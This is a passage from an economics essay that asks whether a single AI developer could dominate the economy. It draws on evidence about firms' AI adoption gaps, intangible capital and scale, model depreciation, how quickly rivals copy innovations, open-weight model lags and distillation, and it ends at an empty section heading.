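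An earlier edition used a different measure. OpenAI found that the top firms used 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, and the rest came from longer and more complex work.

The firms that use AI most have the same models as everyone else, but they connect those models to more of their own systems. At these firms, 21% of active users work each week with plugins, which give an agent access to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. The gap in token use between the two groups ranged from 5.3 times in manufacturing to 11.7 times in information and technology.

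Company size matters more for whether a firm adopts AI than for how heavily the firm uses it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the American public companies that had bought ChatGPT for their staff had more assets, more employees and higher research spending than those that had not. Among firms that do use it, the gap between heavy and typical users is wide at every company size, so a small firm can also become a heavy user.

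Nobody yet knows how much the heavy users gain. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that OpenAI's researchers found no significant link between a firm's revenue per employee and how intensively it used ChatGPT. But they measured revenue before the firms adopted ChatGPT, so the result shows that firms with high revenue per employee did not go on to use it more intensively, and cannot show whether heavy use later raised revenue.

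OpenAI also has an interest in these findings, since it sells the tokens and benefits if other companies worry about falling behind. All five researchers were its employees or paid contractors. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Capelouto (2026), in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, that high token use does not necessarily mean high productivity and that the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult" to measure.

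Chatterji compared the gap to the early internet, saying that the first adopters surged ahead and the rest caught up once the gains were proven. Yet as firms everywhere went online between 2001 and 2013, the laggards fell further behind in productivity, especially in digital industries. AI may be easier to adopt, since employees can give it instructions in ordinary language, but the history of the internet is not good evidence that laggards will catch up soon.

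### What slow adoption does to the developer

When most firms are slow to adopt AI, the early adopters keep their advantage for longer. A bank that uses AI agents well may take customers from other banks for years. But the AI developer may not benefit from this, because it earns nothing from the slow firms until they start paying for AI.

If every customer has the same number of users, and the top tenth of customers use 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the rest, the top tenth account for almost half of all use. Total use would be nearly five times as high if the others caught up. The developer's revenue might rise by less, since it would probably have to cut prices to reach customers who value AI less.

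The delay matters most to a developer with a short lead. Suppose a developer is the only one selling a frontier model for six months, and lagging firms learn to use AI at the catch-up rate of 2010–2014. In that time, they would close only about 5% of their gap with the most productive firms. By the time most firms were ready to pay for a frontier model, several developers might be selling one.

AI use is growing much faster than that catch-up rate would suggest. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that in December business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models, which suit harder and longer problems, as they had seven months earlier. But growth can stall. Forlini notes that OpenAI's business customers barely increased their total use between October and December 2025, when many companies were adopting a rival product, Anthropic's Claude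 Code. Use then rose steeply from January.

A developer could avoid waiting for slow customers by using the AI itself. In Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's staff appear well ahead of its customers in using AI. Nearly all staff use Codex, and the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If such a company went into banking or law, slow adoption would help it, because its competitors would have hardly begun to use AI.

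That strategy comes closer to an economic takeover than renting out a model does, but it would be much harder to carry out. The developer would need licences, premises, equipment and the trust of customers in each new industry. It would also be competing with the companies that buy its AI, which would give them a strong reason to buy from another developer.

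## Why intangible capital favours large firms, and where the advantage ends

Productivity gaps between firms widened fastest in digital industries, where firms depend heavily on software, data and know-how. Once a firm has paid for such intangible capital, it can use it on a huge scale, which helps explain how a few firms become much more productive than the rest. The takeover argument holds only if this advantage continues as an AI developer grows far larger than any past superstar firm.

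### How intangible capital differs from machines

The economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake identify four properties that distinguish intangible capital from machines and buildings. In *Capitalism Without Capital*, a 2019 speech with the same title as their book, Haskel calls them scalability, sunkenness, spillovers and synergies.

Scalability means a firm can use an asset in many places at once. A program that plans routes can direct ten thousand lorries almost as easily as ten, whereas a lorry can make only one delivery at a time. Sunkenness means a firm can recover little of what it spent if a project fails, since half-finished software for one retailer's warehouses is worth little to anyone else. Spillovers are benefits to other firms, which can learn from an idea without paying for it. Synergies arise when assets are worth more together, as when a retailer's sales records make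 its stock-ordering software more accurate.

Suppose an AI developer spends $6 billion a year on research and training, and each customer costs another $20 a year to serve. Its average cost is

average cost = $6 billion / number of customers + $20

| Customers | Average cost per customer |
|---|---|
| 10 million | $620 |
| 100 million | $80 |
| 1 billion | $26 |
| 2 billion | $23 |

A leader with a billion customers could charge $50 and make $24 billion a year in profit, while a rival with 100 million customers would lose money at that price. But if the leader doubled in size, it would save only $3 per customer. Spreading a fixed cost over more sales gives a large firm a big advantage over a small one but hardly any over another large one. To keep increasing its advantage, the leader has to spend its extra revenue on better intangible capital.

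### Where intangible capital has accumulated

Crouzet and Eberly (2019), in *Understanding Weak Capital Investment*, found that listed American companies with large market shares had more of their capital in intangible form than others in the same industry. When a company's intangible share rose, its market share tended to rise too.

The reasons differed between sectors. In the consumer sector, mostly retailing and wholesaling, companies with more intangible capital were more productive but charged about the same markups. In health care, such companies charged higher markups without being more productive, probably because patents keep competitors away from new drugs. High-tech companies showed both effects, and both effects were small in manufacturing.

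Crouzet and Eberly estimate that growth in intangible capital could account for a 100% rise in labour productivity in the consumer sector, where the total rise was 150%. In high-tech, it could account for a rise of only about 50%, while productivity rose almost fivefold. So most of the gain in high-tech, the sector most like AI, came from something other than growth in intangible capital.

Crouzet and Eberly's main measure of intangible capital mostly records intangibles that companies acquired by buying other companies. A merger can therefore raise both a company's market share and its recorded intangible capital. They used companies' past spending on research, sales and administration to correct for errors in this measure, and got similar results.

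In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2020), Tambe, Hitt and colleagues studied what they call "digital capital", an asset that company accounts leave out. It consists of the staff training, new business processes and other changes that make a firm's computers useful. They used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many IT workers each firm employed, then compared this with the firm's stock market value. In their full sample, each dollar spent on IT workers was associated with roughly $9 to $14 of market value, which suggests that those workers had built valuable assets.

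Market value can also rise because investors pay more for the same assets, as they did in the dot-com boom. To separate price from quantity, Tambe and colleagues used a relation of this form:

price of digital capital = 1 + α × growth rate of digital capital

Here α measures how much harder it is to expand quickly. A firm that doubles its computer systems in a year has to retrain everyone at once, so each addition costs more than it would at a slower pace. Davidson's calculation of monthly doublings leaves out such costs, though AI might reduce them.

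By 2016, digital capital was about a quarter as large as physical capital in the firms that Tambe and colleagues could follow for the whole study period. Most of the growth was in the most valuable tenth of firms, and the less valuable half added almost none. The researchers ranked firms by their value in the final year, after this growth had happened, which may exaggerate the gap.

### A boost to growth, then a drag

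De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, describes how software and other intangible inputs can protect a leader. They raise a firm's fixed costs but reduce the cost of producing one more unit, so firms that use them well can undercut newcomers. In the main version of De Ridder's model, a firm's spending on these inputs is proportional to

φ × (1/s² − 1)

where s is the fraction of the original marginal cost that remains, and φ is low for firms that are good at using software. Halving marginal cost takes 3φ of spending, and halving it again raises the total to 15φ.

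A large firm has more reason to spend this money because it saves on every unit it sells. With this cost function, a firm that sells eight times as much will choose a marginal cost half as high. The table compares three firms with the same φ and shows costs as a percentage of what they would pay without any software.

| Units sold, relative to the smallest firm | Marginal cost | Average cost, including software |
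|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 69% |
| 8 | 25% | 37% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 19% |

In De Ridder's model, the advantage does not shrink as firms grow, because larger firms keep buying better software. But De Ridder chose the model's exponent of 2 to fit ordinary firms, and it may not hold for a company hundreds of times as large.

A challenger with a better product can still lose to such a leader. Suppose the challenger needs a price of $100 to break even and the leader needs only $80. The challenger wins only if customers value its product at least 25% more. In the American version of the model, the average innovation improves a product by about 6%, and about 2% of innovations improve it by 25% or more.

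De Ridder estimates that fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs at listed American firms between 1979 and 2015, and from about 9% to 14% at French firms between 1994 and 2016. The American estimate uses De Loecker and colleagues' disputed markup estimates, but De Ridder finds similar trends with other measures.

When firms that use software unusually well enter the American version of the model, they replace less efficient firms and productivity grows faster for about eight years. After that, fewer new firms enter, because they would often face a leader they cannot undercut. Research also becomes concentrated in the leading firms, where it is less effective because a firm needs four times as many researchers to innovate twice as fast. Long-run growth ends up 0.3 percentage points a year lower than before, compared with 0.1 points lower in the French version.

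An AI developer that followed this path would win customers quickly and then dominate a slower-growing economy, whereas growth accelerates in Davidson's scenario. Growth might slow less if AI could do the research, since the slowdown comes partly from the falling returns to adding human researchers.

### Leaders lose their place less often

Industry leaders seem to have the same protection. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) measured how often one of an industry's four largest firms drops out of the top four within four years. The chance fell from over 20% to around 10%, according to Bessen's figures, quoted by EnterpriseAM. If each rate held for 20 years, a leader's chance of staying in the top four throughout would be about 33% at the old rate and 59% at the new one.

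Bessen and colleagues attribute most of this decline to software that leading firms develop for their own use. *Innovation Faces Huge Obstacles From Big Tech*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Bessen's estimate that companies outside the software business spend more than $240 billion a year on such software, up from $19 billion in 1985. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000.

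Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Kevin Michel, summarising the research for the non-profit SSTI, reports that acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s, before leaders became more secure. Spending on lobbying had no apparent connection with how long leaders stayed on top. Bessen and colleagues also found that leaders lost their place more often where markups were higher, so high markups are not a sign that a leader is secure.

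They describe the result as a "natural oligopoly", in which several large firms use their own software to offer different products. This is better evidence that leading firms keep their position than that one of them defeats the others. The advantage also protects large firms mainly from rivals in their own industry. Bessen and colleagues note, for example, that new technology is still disrupting the newspaper industry as a whole.

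Other firms' intangible capital is an obstacle to a takeover too. An AI developer that tried to enter retailing would have to compete with Walmart's software. AI may weaken this obstacle by making software cheaper to write. But Bessen's idea of proprietary software also includes a firm's data, its workers' skills and the way it organises their work, which a newcomer could not reproduce just by writing code.

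### What an AI developer owns

Four assets show how far these findings apply to AI: model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, customer data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models).

*The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) points out that firms have to store intangible assets in something, and that the form of storage affects who can use them. A related paper, *A Model of Intangible Capital* (2022), gives software, patents and key employees as examples of these forms of storage.

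| Asset | Where it is stored | Can the developer use it in many places at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Computer files | Yes, but every copy needs chips |
| Training methods | Code, documents and researchers' memories | Yes |
| Customer data | Databases | Yes, where contracts and privacy law allow |
| Compute | It is physical equipment | No |

The findings on intangible capital do not cover compute. Haskel classes computer hardware as tangible, along with buildings and vehicles. A chip working at full capacity for one customer cannot also work for another, so running a model costs more than copying ordinary software, especially when an AI agent works on a task for hours.

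This can greatly reduce the advantage of size. If each customer in the earlier example cost $200 a year to serve instead of $20, the average cost per customer would be $260 for a developer with 100 million customers and $206 for one with a billion. The smaller developer's average cost would be 26% higher, instead of three times as high. A large developer might get a discount on chips, but a large buyer of steel might get one too, so that advantage isn't specific to intangible capital.

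### What rivals can learn

Firms cannot keep all the benefits of an idea if others can see or learn it, a problem that Crouzet and colleagues call limited excludability. Some ideas spread to competitors much more easily than others. De Ridder notes that firms usually adapt software to their own needs and rarely patent it, so competitors learn little from it. In *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000*, Bessen (2022) argues that leading firms share so little that regulators should consider making them license their code.

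Patents spread knowledge because inventors have to publish their inventions. In *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that since 2001, knowledge from the largest firms' most novel patents has spread more widely relative to knowledge from other firms' patents. A very large firm can therefore become a more important inventor while its rivals also learn more from it.

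An AI developer can keep its weights on its own servers, but rivals can still study the model's answers. Its training methods leak when researchers publish them or change jobs. Customer data are easier to protect, since competitors never need to see them. Compute does not leak as methods do, because rivals cannot use the leader's chips just by knowing how they work.

Even a rival that learns the methods may take a while to use them well. Brookings' *Digital Capital*, a summary of Tambe and colleagues' research, compares this knowledge to having the blueprints of a competitor's factory but still having to build one. An AI developer would need a research team, data and enough compute, but rival developers already have much of this.

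### How quickly AI models lose value

Intangible capital becomes obsolete faster than most machines. Crouzet and Eberly report official depreciation rates that range from 20% a year for some research and similar assets to almost 70% for assets such as advertising. De Ridder cites estimates of 30% to 40% a year for software, at which it loses half its value in less than two years.

These estimates predate today's large AI models, but such models also age quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its best model, in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. A model can lose much of its value long before its developer withdraws it if customers can get better answers elsewhere or the same answers for less.

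A simplified version of a formula that Crouzet and Eberly use shows how expensive this is:

yearly cost of an asset = its price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

At an interest rate of 5%, a $10 billion factory that loses 5% of its value each year costs $1 billion a year to own. A $10 billion model that loses 70% of its value each year costs $7.5 billion. The developer has to earn that much each year above the model's running costs before it makes any economic profit.

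When models become obsolete quickly, rivals get frequent chances to overtake the leader, but they also have to keep paying for new models. A leader with more customers can spread the cost of each new model over more sales. Obsolescence also hurts a developer with a frontier monopoly less, because its best model keeps most of its value until the developer itself releases a better one.

The developer's other assets may last longer. It can reuse many of its training methods in the next model, and old customer records may remain useful for years, though people's habits change. Chips lose value when better ones arrive, but a data centre's buildings and power connections can serve several generations of chips.

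### Assets that are worth less elsewhere

Many intangible assets are useful only to the firm that built them. Crouzet and Eberly describe three groups of intangible assets. Firms can sell patents, copyrights and brands. They control their databases, internal software and unfinished research, but cannot easily separate these from the business. They do not fully control their employees' skills or their relationships with customers.

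Lenders are reluctant to accept collateral they could not sell if the borrower failed, and Crouzet and Eberly find that industries with more intangible capital tend to have less debt. A firm that cannot borrow must fund its expansion from profits or by selling shares. This would seriously limit a company that needed trillions of dollars before its rivals caught up.

Model weights are unusually easy to move. Another company with suitable chips could run the same files, so a developer could sell or license them, and a thief could use them. Training methods are harder to sell because much of the knowledge is held by people who can leave. Contracts or privacy law may prevent the sale of customer data. Compute is the easiest of the four to borrow against because a lender can take the chips if the developer defaults and find another user, although their price may have fallen by then.

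Know-how can still move when one company buys another. De Ridder cites research that found European workplaces used information technology better after American firms bought them. An AI developer might buy ordinary companies and run them with its own methods. But it would have to pay for them, and their owners would want a share of the expected gains.

### Dependence on other companies' assets

The company that sells a technology often supplies only a small part of what makes it useful. In slides on digital capital, Daniel Rock, one of Tambe's co-authors, attributes 10% of the total investment to computer hardware and similar IT capital, 15% to other technology, and 75% to changes in the customer's organisation. For example, a firm might spend $10 million on a system to manage its business and another $100 million reorganising its work around the system.

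An AI developer faces the same dependence when it rents out a model. A bank that rents the model, for example, has to connect it to its records, retrain staff and decide who checks the results, and the bank will own most of the resulting digital capital. The benefits can take time to appear. In data ending around 2000, Tambe and colleagues found that a firm's digital capital best predicted its productivity about three years later.

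However, a seller can benefit when its product is a small part of the customer's total cost. If the supplier in Rock's example doubled its price, the customer's total cost would rise from $110 million to $120 million, only 9%. Reorganising around one system also exposes the customer to the hold-up problem that Carvalho describes, in which the developer raises its price once switching is costly.

A shortage of other inputs could reduce the developer's income even if its AI became far more capable. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques, 2025) describes an economy that depends on a scarce "bottleneck" input. If capital or labour depends heavily enough on that input, making that capital or labour more productive lowers its price and its share of income.

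A simple formula shows how this could happen with AI:

output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

Here A is the amount of AI work and B is the amount of a scarce input, such as factory capacity. If both are 1, output is 1, and in a competitive market each input earns half. If A rises to 10 while B stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.8. AI work now earns about 9% of that, so its income falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

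A monopolist could keep its price up by supplying less AI. If we ignore the cost of supplying AI, it would earn the most in this example by keeping A at 1. To earn more, it would also have to expand the scarce input by building factories, or find a way to do without them.

Such a bottleneck can limit each of the four assets. Weights are useless without compute, and training methods need both compute and data. Customer data have little value if the developer lacks permission to act on them, as when an AI system identifies a good treatment but only a doctor may prescribe it. Compute needs electricity and new chips. A developer that owned more of these assets would depend less on partners, but it would have to invest in slower-growing physical businesses.

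### How much one company can manage

A firm's span of control is how much activity its managers can oversee effectively. Software can be copied to a thousand shops, but someone still has to deal with broken freezers and bad managers in each one. *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope* (Jiang and Rubinton, 2024) models this trade-off, in which a firm with more sites gets more use from its software but has higher management costs. In US census data, Jiang and Rubinton found that firms with more sites were more likely to invest in custom software, but spent a smaller share of their investment on it.

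Information technology can let each manager supervise more people. Bessen argues that Walmart's systems let store managers respond to local demand while headquarters watches their results. On his account, some important decisions moved to the stores, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Walmart as an example of central control. An AI developer might therefore need good local managers, human or AI, even if its headquarters had excellent information.

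The limit is weak for a developer that only rents out its model, because the same weights can serve every industry while customers manage their own staff and premises. Training methods also need little extra management as sales grow. Customer data are harder to manage across many industries, because hospital and bank records have different uses and legal restrictions. Building compute requires land, construction crews and power supplies in many places. A developer that ran most of the economy itself would have all these problems, plus those of the businesses it had taken over.

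AI managers might eventually handle much of this work. But a wider span of control could help several firms at once, as it does in a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that De Ridder describes. In that model, the most efficient firms expand at first and overall markups rise, much as in De Ridder's own model. Later, these firms increasingly compete with one another, which reduces their profits and their incentive to innovate. If several developers had equally good AI managers, each might grow enormously before competing with the others in the same markets.

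## How quickly rivals copy a leader

An AI developer keeps its advantage only until rivals reproduce it. In Davidson's calculation, the company had nine months before a rival caught up. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how fast ordinary firms copy one another, and several groups now measure how many months some AI models trail others.

### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 13 industries how soon rivals learned about their technology. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals usually knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They usually knew in detail how it worked within about a year after it was developed. Competitors will therefore often hear of a three-year project before it is half finished.

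Besides hiring engineers and taking products apart, rivals learned from suppliers, customers and patent applications.

Even when a rival knows how a product works, copying it takes time and money. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. At that ratio, if a developer spent ten months on a new AI model, a rival that started copying it on the day of its release would need about seven. Rivals copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

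### What firms rely on to prevent copying

Patents matter less to most firms than one might expect. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 American research managers to rate several kinds of protection from 1 to 7. For new products, being first averaged 5.4, patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6.

Secrecy had become more important as a way to protect innovations by 1994, when Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). The laboratories estimated what share of their innovations each method protected effectively.

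| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy protects the process of training an AI model better than it protects the product, because every customer can see the model's answers.

### How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that the hope of temporary extra profits drives innovation.

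Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $100 product for $90. If nobody could copy the method, the firm could still charge almost $100 and keep nearly all of the $10 saving. But once rivals can also make the product for about $90, competition pushes the price down and buyers get most of the saving.

The innovator's share therefore depends on how much of the saving it keeps at first and how quickly that extra profit disappears. If the saving itself lasts indefinitely, a simple version of the calculation is

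share kept = α × r / (r + λ)

Here α is the share of the saving the innovator keeps at first, λ is the yearly rate at which its extra profit shrinks, and r is the interest rate used to convert future money into today's. Nordhaus estimated α at about 7% from data on American business from 1948 to 2001, when productivity growth mostly lowered prices and did little to raise profits. He put λ at about 20% a year. In the example, the firm would keep 70 cents of the $10 saving in the first year and 56 cents in the second. With r at 9%, the formula gives his figure of 2.2%.

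An innovator could increase its share by keeping more of the saving at first or by slowing the copying.

| Share kept at first (α) | Yearly loss of extra profit (λ) | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 32% |
| 50% | 70% | 6% |

The last row may be the closest to AI today. A developer with by far the best model might keep half of the value at first, but it would lose most of that profit within two years.

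This is a serious problem for the takeover argument. If AI doubled world output, one developer would have to keep the entire gain to end up with half of the total. If it kept 2.2% of the gain, it would have 1.1% of world output, which is a windfall but far short of a takeover.

Nordhaus's figure is an average, though, and most of the innovators it covers had competitors. A developer with a lasting monopoly on frontier AI could keep a far larger share of the value it created, because customers' only alternatives would be older models or human workers. His estimate therefore cannot rule out a takeover, but it does show that the developer would need unusually strong protection from copying.

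### How many months AI models trail the leaders

Most measurements of the lag in AI compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The newest are in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses an index that combines scores from many tests. The calculation is

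lag = today's date − the first date on which a public closed model had scored as high

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. If a new open-weight model came out every four months and was always two months behind at release, the lag would rise from two months to six before each new release, and would average four.

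Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ partly because they measure the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, and found that the best open-weight models were four months behind between January and late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if chance could plausibly explain the closed model's higher score. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

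The average gap in scores, 8 points on Epoch AI's index, also suggests the longer figure. Epoch found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

The choice of tests can matter even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, soon after its release in April. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were not public.

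CAISI treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. Each extra 200 points of ability on its published scale triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

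Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, so the larger gap is probably closer to what a demanding customer would notice. Tests of particular skills also tend to give longer lags than the broad indexes do:

- In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The lag was longer in simulated attacks with many steps than in short tasks.
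- A later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in similar skills, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- On questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If it doubled every month, the same lag would let them complete tasks 21 times as long. The gap in capability therefore grows if progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays the same.

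### Whether the lag has changed since 2024

The estimates disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on another broad index, shows it falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. AISI also found that the lag in hacking ability had fallen from a range of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But Epoch's average rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

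Some of the apparent fall in the lag depends on starting with DeepSeek's V3 model, which was ten months behind. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek's R1, released a month after V3, was only 130 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind in July 2024, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release this December. These figures show no clear trend. The safest conclusion is that open-weight models have stayed within a year of the leaders, and usually within eight months.

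Since 2023, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The average lag is longer than that for open-weight models over much the same period, probably in part because some of the best early open-weight models, such as Llama, were American.

### The leader's closest rivals

To monopolize frontier AI, a developer has to stay ahead of its closest rival, which is usually another American company with a closed model. Epoch's scores from May 2026 show roughly how close these companies were. The last column converts the point gap into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

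| Developer | Best public model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 months |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 months |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the first four is uncertain. That order also changed quickly. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score had risen by about 15 points in less than six months, twice the earlier pace, so a gap of a few points now means a shorter lead in time.

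A lead of eight months, the longest recent estimate for open-weight models, would be too short for a takeover at the growth rates Davidson considers likely. A developer whose output doubled every year, relative to everyone else's, would grow by about 60% in eight months. If its output doubled every month, it would grow 256-fold, enough to take a company from 1% of world output to well over half.

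### Published methods and known successes

A lag measures how soon rivals reach the leader's level, whether or not they copied anything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with much less computing power stay close to the leader, and finds that copying helps them more than original research does.

Just knowing that something can be done sometimes helps rivals do it. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although public information about it was limited. OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months, several other developers had reasoning models, some trained with several times less computing power.

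Epoch still doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even if a rival understood a new model on the day of its release, training its own version might take three months, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which suggests that they cannot simply copy published methods.

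The leader can also copy its rivals. Open-weight developers often publish their methods along with their models, so a leader that keeps its own methods secret may learn more from them than they learn from it.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It counted a move as an AI move if the record of the job the person left included AI-related terms.

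The 10% of companies that hired the most people from AI jobs made 73% of all such hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. In the United States, a company with twice as many earlier AI hires as another tended to attract slightly more than twice as many new ones.

This could help a leader collect its rivals' knowledge, but a tenth of the 2,255 companies in the American network alone in 2022 would still be more than 200. The most central companies also changed often. About 73% of the American companies at the centre of the AI network kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other jobs.

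The data leave out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and end in 2022, before the rush to hire researchers that followed ChatGPT. They are therefore better evidence of where large companies found people with AI skills than of how secrets spread between the leading developers.

Leading developers probably have an advantage on pay. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after allowing for lower prices in China. But researchers also leave for smaller rivals, and some have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral.

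### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival does not need to know how the stronger model works.

DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own R1. The table gives the models' scores on hard contest mathematics (AIME), easier contest mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Size is the number of parameters a model uses at once.

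| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's ability on the easier mathematics but lost much more in science. A rival can therefore copy a narrow skill cheaply, but needs a much larger model to copy another model's whole range of abilities.

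Epoch judges, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can reduce the computing power a rival needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But to reason well in many settings, a model also has to learn from its own trial and error, and its developer has to build the environments for that.

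The US and Chinese governments now disagree over distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms…* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals…* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

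The second view fits Epoch's estimates better. The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes a similar view in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch to the frontier. If that is right, stopping distillation would lengthen these companies' lag but would not leave them far behind.

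### Models that anyone can download

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers and adapt it to its own work, so it gets the model's abilities without having to replicate them. The developer cannot later withdraw the model or raise its price, which protects the company from the hold-up problem that Carvalho describes.

American companies use Chinese open-weight models in this way, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and say companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (reported in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from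 House chairmen*, 2026).

Those restrictions would remove some of the leading developers' cheapest competitors, at least from government work. The chairs also want the United States to develop more open-weight models of its own, which would restore some of that competition.

Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge for older tasks but have less effect on new ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leader could keep earning a great deal from the newest tasks, even while losing each one to open-weight models after a few months. It could take over the economy this way only if the newest tasks were worth more than all the others combined.

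### What slows copying

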